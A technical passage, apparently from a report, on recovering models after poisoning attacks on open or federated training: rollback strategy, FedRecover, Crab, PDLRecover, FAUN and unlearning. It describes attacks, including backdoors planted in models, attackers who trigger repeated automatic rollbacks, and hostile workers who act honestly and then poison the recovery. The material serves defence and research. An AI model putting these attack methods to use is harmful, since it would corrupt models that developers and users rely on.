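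Most of these searches fail when the damage builds up slowly. Suppose an attack that begins at step 41,300 adds 0.001 to the loss every 1,000 steps, and the operator can reliably detect only a difference of 0.01. The first checkpoint to fail the test will come from around step 51,300, so the operator will resume from a model that the attack has been damaging for almost 10,000 steps. If fake workers push the model from the first round, as in Xie and colleagues' PoisonedFL attack, the only clean checkpoint is the untrained model. Cao and colleagues doubt that a federated server can simply roll back, since it does not know in which round the attack happened.

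### The precedent of loss spikes

Developers of large language models already roll back training to recover from ordinary loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss that can leave the model worse if they last. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, reports that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, had roughly 20 spikes. Each time, the developers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it. The developers of OPT, a language model from Meta, handled similar problems by lowering the learning rate before restarting.

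Rolling back a hundred steps was usually enough for PaLM because a loss spike is visible almost immediately. In both cases, the developers also changed something before trying again, since an exact replay would probably have produced the same spike.

Current practice is more selective. *K2-V2* (2025), on an earlier model from the same university, reports continuing training after a narrow spike but rolling back after a cluster of wide ones. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, describes a system that skips the affected update, mixes its data back into later batches at random, and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists. Reusing the data avoids wasting good examples, but it also returns any poisoned data to the run.

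The 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon run rolled back past its latest checkpoint 40 times in 450,000 steps, by up to 4,217 steps. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same place. Five of the next six attempts to get that far also spiked. Training got past that point only after the run returned to step 196,000. It later ran into trouble again, and the system resumed from step 200,500 more than 40 times before returning to step 200,000 solved the problem.

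*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) offers a likely explanation for why spikes can return after a rollback. The researchers skipped every batch with an unusually high loss and restored an earlier optimizer state, but the spikes came back later. They concluded that the parameters and optimizer state caused the spikes, and that individual batches only triggered them. An attack can likewise weaken a model well before its loss jumps, so restoring the last checkpoint before the jump may also restore the cause. If the problem returns after the attacker has gone, the next attempt should start from a much earlier checkpoint.

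### What to restore and what to change

| Part of the run | What to do with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, optimizer state and learning-rate schedule | Restore all three from the same clean save | A mismatch can itself disturb training |
| Position in the data | Restore it, then leave out suspect sources | Training would otherwise skip good text or repeat the poison |
| Workers' own momentum and unsent remainders | Reset them to zero | They sit on other people's machines, and the operator rarely has clean copies |
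| Reference averages used by defences | Restore them, or rebuild them with trusted workers | A contaminated average makes false updates look normal |
| Bans, credentials and reputation scores | Keep the current ones | Old records would readmit the attacker with a good rating |

An operator who restores the whole system from a backup can accidentally revert bans and reputation scores too, so these belong in a separate database that a rollback does not touch.

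The operator of an open run cannot reset contributors' machines directly, but can make them rejoin. In Agora, Avraham and colleagues saved a checkpoint to cloud storage every 500 steps. The operator of a system like this could stop renewing credentials, remove the contaminated checkpoints and readmit contributors from the clean one. In a pipeline, all stages must be restored from checkpoints saved at the same step, because each stage's layers have adapted to the activations that the others produce.

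Before resuming, the operator also has to block the route the attacker used. A banned worker can return under another name, so a ban does little unless new identities are hard to create or newcomers spend time on probation. If the false updates got past the aggregation rule, the operator should test a stronger rule on the stored updates from the attack. If the attack used poisoned documents, the operator should remove their whole source, because skipping one batch, as PaLM's developers did, leaves the rest of that source in the queue.

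An operator who knows that an attack occurred but not who was responsible can repeat the lost steps on trusted machines only, then readmit contributors in groups. If the damage returns after a group joins, the operator has far fewer suspects to check. Training is slower until everyone is back, and an attacker may behave well until then.

### Rolling back a backdoor

Rollback is less effective against a backdoor than against an untargeted attack, because the onset of a backdoor leaves little or no mark on the loss curve, as in the pipeline attack by Ersoy and colleagues. The operator may discover the backdoor only after releasing the model, so the detection delay includes the rest of the run and every later training stage.

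Once someone discovers a backdoor's trigger, finding when the backdoor appeared can be easier than finding when slow degradation began, because the operator can try the trigger on each saved model. A working backdoor changes the model's answers enough to be far easier to measure than a loss that is 0.01 too high. A checkpoint that passes may still not be clean, because some backdoors emerge only during later, harmless fine-tuning, as in the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned. To catch these, the operator would have to fine-tune each candidate checkpoint in the same way before testing it.

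Accepting a slightly contaminated checkpoint is also riskier when the attack plants a backdoor. A partly learned backdoor can still give an attacker control of a user's machine, whereas slight damage from an untargeted attack lowers accuracy a little and may fade.

### Forcing an operator to roll back repeatedly

An attacker can use rollbacks to stall training. Suppose the attacker in the worked example returns under a new name and attacks again 300 steps after every restart. The run resumes from step 41,000, the attack begins at step 41,300, and the next checkpoint, at step 42,000, is contaminated. When the operator detects the attack at step 48,000, the latest clean checkpoint is still the one from step 41,000. This cycle can repeat indefinitely without any progress. At Agora's average pace of 1,500 steps a day, each cycle would waste almost five days.

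Frequent saves help more in this situation than against a single attack. With a save every 250 steps, each cycle gains 250 steps but requires computing 7,000. Faster detection improves the ratio of steps gained to steps computed much more. If the operator notices within 300 steps, the run gains 250 steps for every 600 it computes.

When attacks are further apart, the share of the computation that survives is roughly

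(g − s/2) / (g + d)

where g is the number of honest steps between a restart and the next attack. If g is 10,000, the other numbers in the example give 57%, so the run costs nearly twice as much as planned.

Automatic rollback makes such an attack easier to carry out. The K2-Horizon monitor checks the loss every 30 minutes and triggers a rollback if the loss stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 at least once. In a run open to strangers, an attacker who could meet those conditions would make a system like this discard everything since the last save before the bad steps, even if honest training would have repaired the damage within minutes. The monitor also has no limit on how often it can return to the same checkpoint, which allowed the run to resume from step 200,500 more than 40 times. The K2 team deliberately left out a limit so that repeated failures would draw an engineer's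 attention. That is reasonable on a private cluster, but an open run would do better to pause after the second or third failure, because every further attempt takes the attacker almost no effort.

The operator can also roll back only as a last resort, after excluding suspected workers and checking whether the model is already recovering. Only losses measured on the operator's own machines should trigger a rollback. If attacks continue, the operator can repeat the attacked part of the run with only trusted workers and save a checkpoint before readmitting others. The attacker then can't undo that part of the run, but the operator has to supply the computing power that the contributors were supposed to provide.

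## Rebuilding a model when no clean checkpoint is known

An operator who has identified the hostile workers may still not know in which round their attack began. In that case, only the untrained model is certain to be clean. The operator can retrain from it without the hostile workers, or try to reach nearly the same model with less work.

### Retraining from scratch

Retraining removes everything the expelled workers contributed, but every honest worker has to repeat its share of the run. The Agora run took 40 days, so repeating it would take about as long, and the volunteers would have to stay for it. In federated learning, the work falls on phones and other small devices, and some honest workers may have left and taken their data with them.

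Cao and colleagues tried to rebuild models by storing every update during training and replaying only the honest ones from the start, but the resulting models were little better than random guessing. In the earlier one-parameter rollback example, the server would have stored the honest gradients 1.0, 1.9 and 1.71. Replaying them from the starting value of 1.0 gives 0.539 instead of the correct 0.729, the same error as subtracting the false contribution at the end.

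### How FedRecover estimates the missing updates

FedRecover, the method that Cao and colleagues designed, corrects each stored update for the difference between the old model and the new one:

estimated gᵢ(t) = stored gᵢ(t) + Hᵢ · (θ_new(t) − θ_old(t))

The formula works like FLDetector's predictions, except that each worker has its own Hᵢ. In the example, the honest gradient equals the parameter's value, so H is 1. At the second step, the new parameter is 0.9 and the old one was 1.9, so the estimate is 1.9 + (0.9 − 1.9) = 0.9, which is exactly what the worker would have sent. The third estimate is 0.81, and the parameter ends at 0.729.

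The server approximates Hᵢ for a neural network using L-BFGS, a standard method that needs a few rounds in which the worker has computed a real update for both the old and the new model. For example, if the models have one parameter and differ by 0.1, and the worker's updates differ by 0.2, Hᵢ is about 2.

Recovery starts from the original untrained model. In the first 20 rounds, the warm-up, the remaining workers compute real updates, which give the server the differences it needs. After that, the server estimates the updates and combines them using the same aggregation rule as before. Every tenth round, it requests real updates to correct accumulated errors and refresh its approximation of H. It also requests a real update from a worker whenever any entry of that worker's estimated update is abnormally large. The threshold is high enough that, in any round, at most one in a million entries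 of the honest workers' stored updates exceeded it. In the last five rounds, the workers compute all the updates again.

Without the checks for abnormal estimates, a recovery of T rounds requires

T_w + T_f + ⌊(T − T_w − T_f)/T_c⌋

rounds of real work, where T_w is the number of warm-up rounds, T_f the number of final rounds and T_c the interval between corrections. For 1,000 rounds with 20 for warm-up, 10 at the end and a correction every 20 rounds, this gives 20 + 10 + 48 = 78, a saving of about 92%. That interval may be too long, though. In tests by Cao and colleagues, accuracy hardly changed with corrections up to ten rounds apart but fell when the gaps became too long.

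### What FedRecover achieved

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing, shopping records and phone-sensor recordings of people's movements. A fifth of the workers were hostile and attacked in every round. The server combined the workers' updates using the median, the trimmed mean or an average weighted by each worker's amount of data. The untargeted attack was Trim, which Fang and colleagues had designed against the trimmed mean. FedRecover's models were about as accurate as retrained ones on all four datasets.

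*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) repeated the MNIST experiment with nearly the same settings and also measured the error before recovery. The table combines results from both studies.

| Error on MNIST | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| After the Trim attack | 23% | 41% | 20% |
| Replaying stored updates | 90% | 90% | 90% |
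| FedRecover, Cao and colleagues | 5% | 8% | 7% |
| FedRecover, Wang and colleagues | 5% | 11% | 15% |
| Retraining from scratch | 5% | 7% | 6% |

With FedRecover, the workers did 87 to 88% less computation and communication than in retraining. In a repeat by Wang and colleagues, however, FedRecover with the trimmed mean removed only about a third of the extra error that the attack had caused. FedRecover also worked against backdoors. With the trimmed mean and 40 of 100 workers hostile, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1%, and the model's ordinary error was 7%, the same as after retraining.

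The estimates were essential to these results. When the server used only the real updates that workers computed on schedule and skipped all other rounds, the error was between 52% and 67%. Under the trimmed mean, the error rose from 7% to 37% without the periodic corrections, and to 26% without the checks for abnormal estimates.

FedRecover reduces the load on workers but not necessarily the total load. Jiang and colleagues measured 2.67 seconds per recovery round on MNIST, compared with 1.47 for retraining, because the server has to estimate every update. This trade-off makes sense when the workers are phones and the server is powerful, but an operator who owns all the machines may gain nothing. Workers with fast processors and slow connections can instead retrain with more local steps between messages. With 50 batches per round, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but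 more than 30 times as much computation by the workers.

### Crab: storing less and starting later

Jiang and colleagues designed Crab to store less history and avoid returning to the untrained model. During training, the server starts a new window each time the loss falls by 10%. From each window, it keeps the 60% of rounds in which the model's predictions changed most, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions. From each of those rounds, it keeps the 70% of workers' updates that are closest in direction to the combined update, which leaves 42% of all updates.

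Once the server has chosen a stored model on which the hostile workers had little recorded influence, the honest workers train from it. The server keeps the direction of each new update but gives it the length of the stored one:

calibrated update = ‖stored update‖ · new update / ‖new update‖

The workers compute real updates in every recovery round, unlike in FedRecover. The saving comes from running fewer rounds, at most 24 instead of 40 in the experiments.

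In those experiments, 10 of the 20 workers planted a backdoor that also lowered accuracy on MNIST to 46.7%. Crab raised it to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining. After an untargeted attack, Crab's models reached 89.4% on MNIST, 87.7% on pictures of clothing and 63.1% on CIFAR10. Jiang and colleagues call this attack Trim, but their hostile workers only added noise to a random tenth of the parameters or replaced them with random numbers. The original Trim attack pushes each parameter in a chosen direction, so these results are weak evidence that Crab can repair the damage from that attack.

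Crab is also unlikely to include an update that points against the combined one in the 70% it stores. It then counts that update's influence in the round as zero, even though the update entered the model. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the worker did little harm. But untargeted attackers often push against the honest direction, so Crab could return to a model that is more contaminated than its records indicate.

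Jiang and colleagues call the recovery certified because they prove a limit on the distance between Crab's model and a retrained one. But in the proof, both runs start from the model Crab returned to, so the limit does not cover harm already in that model. The proof adds up how far each run could move from this shared start, so the limit also loosens as recovery gets longer.

### Recovery without a trusted server

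FedRecover and Crab require the server to store each worker's updates, which rules out secure aggregation and could expose private data if someone later broke into the server. *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the server. Each worker splits its updates into secret shares and gives one to every other worker. A single share reveals nothing, but the workers can combine enough shares to compute the sum of all the updates. They then run a version of FedRecover on the shares.

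Li and colleagues trained models with 200 workers, up to 60 of which planted a backdoor. With 60 hostile workers, accuracy on the two image datasets fell to about 24%. PDLRecover raised it to about 91%, two points below retraining, and took about a third less time than retraining. Its schedule required real updates in only about 81 of 1,000 rounds, so the estimation and secret sharing probably took up much of the time it could have saved.

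The method also has a mathematical weakness. Adding up secret shares works because addition is linear, but L-BFGS multiplies and inverts quantities built from the shares. The reconstructed estimate may therefore differ from the one FedRecover would compute. Li and colleagues define the combined approximation of H as whatever the shares produce, but this definition does not prove that the approximation is accurate.

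### Starting from the poisoned model

Some newer methods keep the poisoned model and try to repair it. *FedTrident* (2026), a paper on classifying road conditions, describes subtracting an attacker's averaged past contributions from the shared model. This takes little computation, but it does not fully account for how those contributions changed later honest updates.

The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the attacker's contributions and then trains the resulting model to imitate the original on unlabelled data. This suits a backdoored model, which still handles ordinary inputs well, but is poorly suited to untargeted attacks because they degrade the model being imitated.

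Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) propose FAUN in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*. FAUN needs only the hostile workers' last ten updates and a small clean dataset. The server averages each hostile worker's updates and uses the clean data to find a nearby update that would do the most harm. For ten rounds it uses these updates to cancel the attack while the honest workers continue training, and then ordinary training resumes. The table gives their results on MNIST after the Trim attack, with six of 20 workers hostile. FedEraser is an earlier method that Crab builds on.

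| Method | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 70.4% | – |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 124 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 490 s |
| Crab | 93.6% | 376 s |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 790 s |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 406 s |

FAUN also raised accuracy from 31.3% to 82.2% on CIFAR10 and from 56.8% to 89.4% on a set of news articles, within about two points of retraining. But Zhao and colleagues note that accuracy returns mainly through the ordinary training, and they don't report results for the same 50 rounds without the cancelling step. For untargeted harm, expelling the attackers and continuing to train may work nearly as well. The sign of the cancelling term is also worth checking before implementing FAUN, because the printed formula subtracts the harmful gradients, as the original training did, and so would repeat the damage.

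A server with enough clean data can also fine-tune the poisoned model without the workers' help. On MNIST, Cao and colleagues needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover, and the error was much higher when those examples had a different mix of digits from the workers' data.

### Hostile workers that the detector missed

Retraining and the methods that approximate it start with a list of hostile workers, which may be incomplete. Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover still matched retraining when the detector missed some attackers, except when the server used plain averaging and the detector missed 40% or more of them. Missed attackers can act only in the few rounds when the server asks workers for real updates.

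Wang and colleagues then designed an attack on the recovery. The hostile workers behave honestly during the original training to avoid being expelled, then send updates during recovery that pull the new model towards the poisoned one. With 16 of the 80 remaining workers hostile, FedRecover's error was 24% under the mean, 39% under the median and 23% under the trimmed mean, compared with 23%, 41% and 20% for the poisoned model. The recovery therefore achieved almost nothing. The attack worked about as well when the attackers did not know the aggregation rule.

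As a defence, Wang and colleagues propose UnlearnGuard, which compares each estimate of a worker's update with that worker's stored updates from the last five rounds. In one version, the estimate must lie no further from those updates than they lie from one another. The better version compares directions and rescales the estimate to a typical length. It reduced the error under attack to 6% with the mean or trimmed mean and 9% with the median. However, if an estimate fails the test, the server requests a real update from the worker, which a hidden attacker can falsify. The experiments used only MNIST, and the proof assumes the server has already found every hostile worker.

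### Proofs and large models

The main theorem about FedRecover limits the distance between its model and a retrained one. If both start from the same weights, the distance after many rounds is at most

γM / (1 − √(1 − γμ))

where γ is the learning rate, M a limit on the error of each estimate and μ the strong convexity of the loss. For a small learning rate, this is roughly 2M/μ, so good estimates and a steeply curved loss keep the models close. Neural networks are generally not strongly convex, and nothing in the proof shows that M is small for them. The theorem also assumes plain averaging and a complete list of attackers. The theorems for PDLRecover and UnlearnGuard rest on the same convexity assumption.

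Storage grows with the number of parameters, workers and rounds. Cao and colleagues needed at most 200 GB in their experiments. They estimate about 100 TB for a million workers that each take part in 100 rounds of training ResNet-20, a small image classifier.

For Covenant-72B, one full update at two bytes per parameter would take 144 GB, so storing about 17 updates per round for roughly 5,400 rounds would take about 13,000 TB. The compressed updates that participants actually sent would probably fit into 200 TB, which is affordable for such a project. But FedRecover's correction formula would not apply to them directly, because it treats each stored update as a gradient at the shared model, while each Covenant update condensed 30 steps of training and included leftovers from earlier rounds.

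None of the experiments on FedRecover, Crab, PDLRecover, UnlearnGuard and FAUN included a large language model. The largest network named in the papers is ResNet-50, an image classifier almost 3,000 times smaller than Covenant-72B. For now, operators of large open runs should not count on any of these methods to replace clean checkpoints.

### Unlearning poisoned examples

When the poison came in through centrally collected data, defenders can retrain without the poisoned examples, which is the equivalent of expelling workers. Machine unlearning instead tries to alter the finished model to resemble one trained without them. Researchers developed it mainly to honour requests to delete personal data.

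*Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that unlearning restored much of a small CIFAR10 classifier's accuracy even when up to half the training labels were false. But in *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark that also used CIFAR10, a method of the same general type lost accuracy when the number of flipped labels to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested several practical methods and concluded that they are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining.

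These methods normally need a list of the poisoned examples, and that list is seldom complete. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, retraining failed to remove the effects of manipulating 1% of the data even when the developers knew 80% of the manipulated examples. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) reports that methods designed for a complete list tend to fail suddenly rather than gradually as the share of poisoned examples that is known falls.

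An incomplete list of the corrupted documents should matter less for general degradation than for a backdoor, because a few hundred remaining documents can sustain a backdoor. Halder and colleagues fitted a formula for damage to language models trained on corrupted text. When the formula's exponent is 1, damage is proportional to the amount of corruption, so retraining without 80% of the corrupted text would remove 80% of the damage.

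*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs neither the list nor the original data, only a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption. The method uses these examples to find the change in weights that the corruption causes, then subtracts a multiple of that change from the model's weights. It recovered a large part of the accuracy lost to false labels. The developer still has to know what kind of corruption to imitate, which is difficult if the only symptom is a slightly high loss.

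Attackers can also increase the computation that unlearning requires. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) designed training examples whose removal forces a certified unlearning method to retrain the whole model. An operator who planned for deletions that need little compute could therefore need enough for a full training run.

For a large language model with slight general damage, extra training on trusted text may be the cheapest repair. In the earlier example of a predicted loss curve, an attack raised the final loss by 0.01, about as much as training on 27% less text. If the damaged model learns like one that simply stopped early, it can reach the planned loss with extra text equal to 27% of the original amount, while retraining would need the full amount again. That assumption could be wrong, so the operator should measure the loss during the first few per cent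 of the extra training and check that it falls as predicted before continuing.
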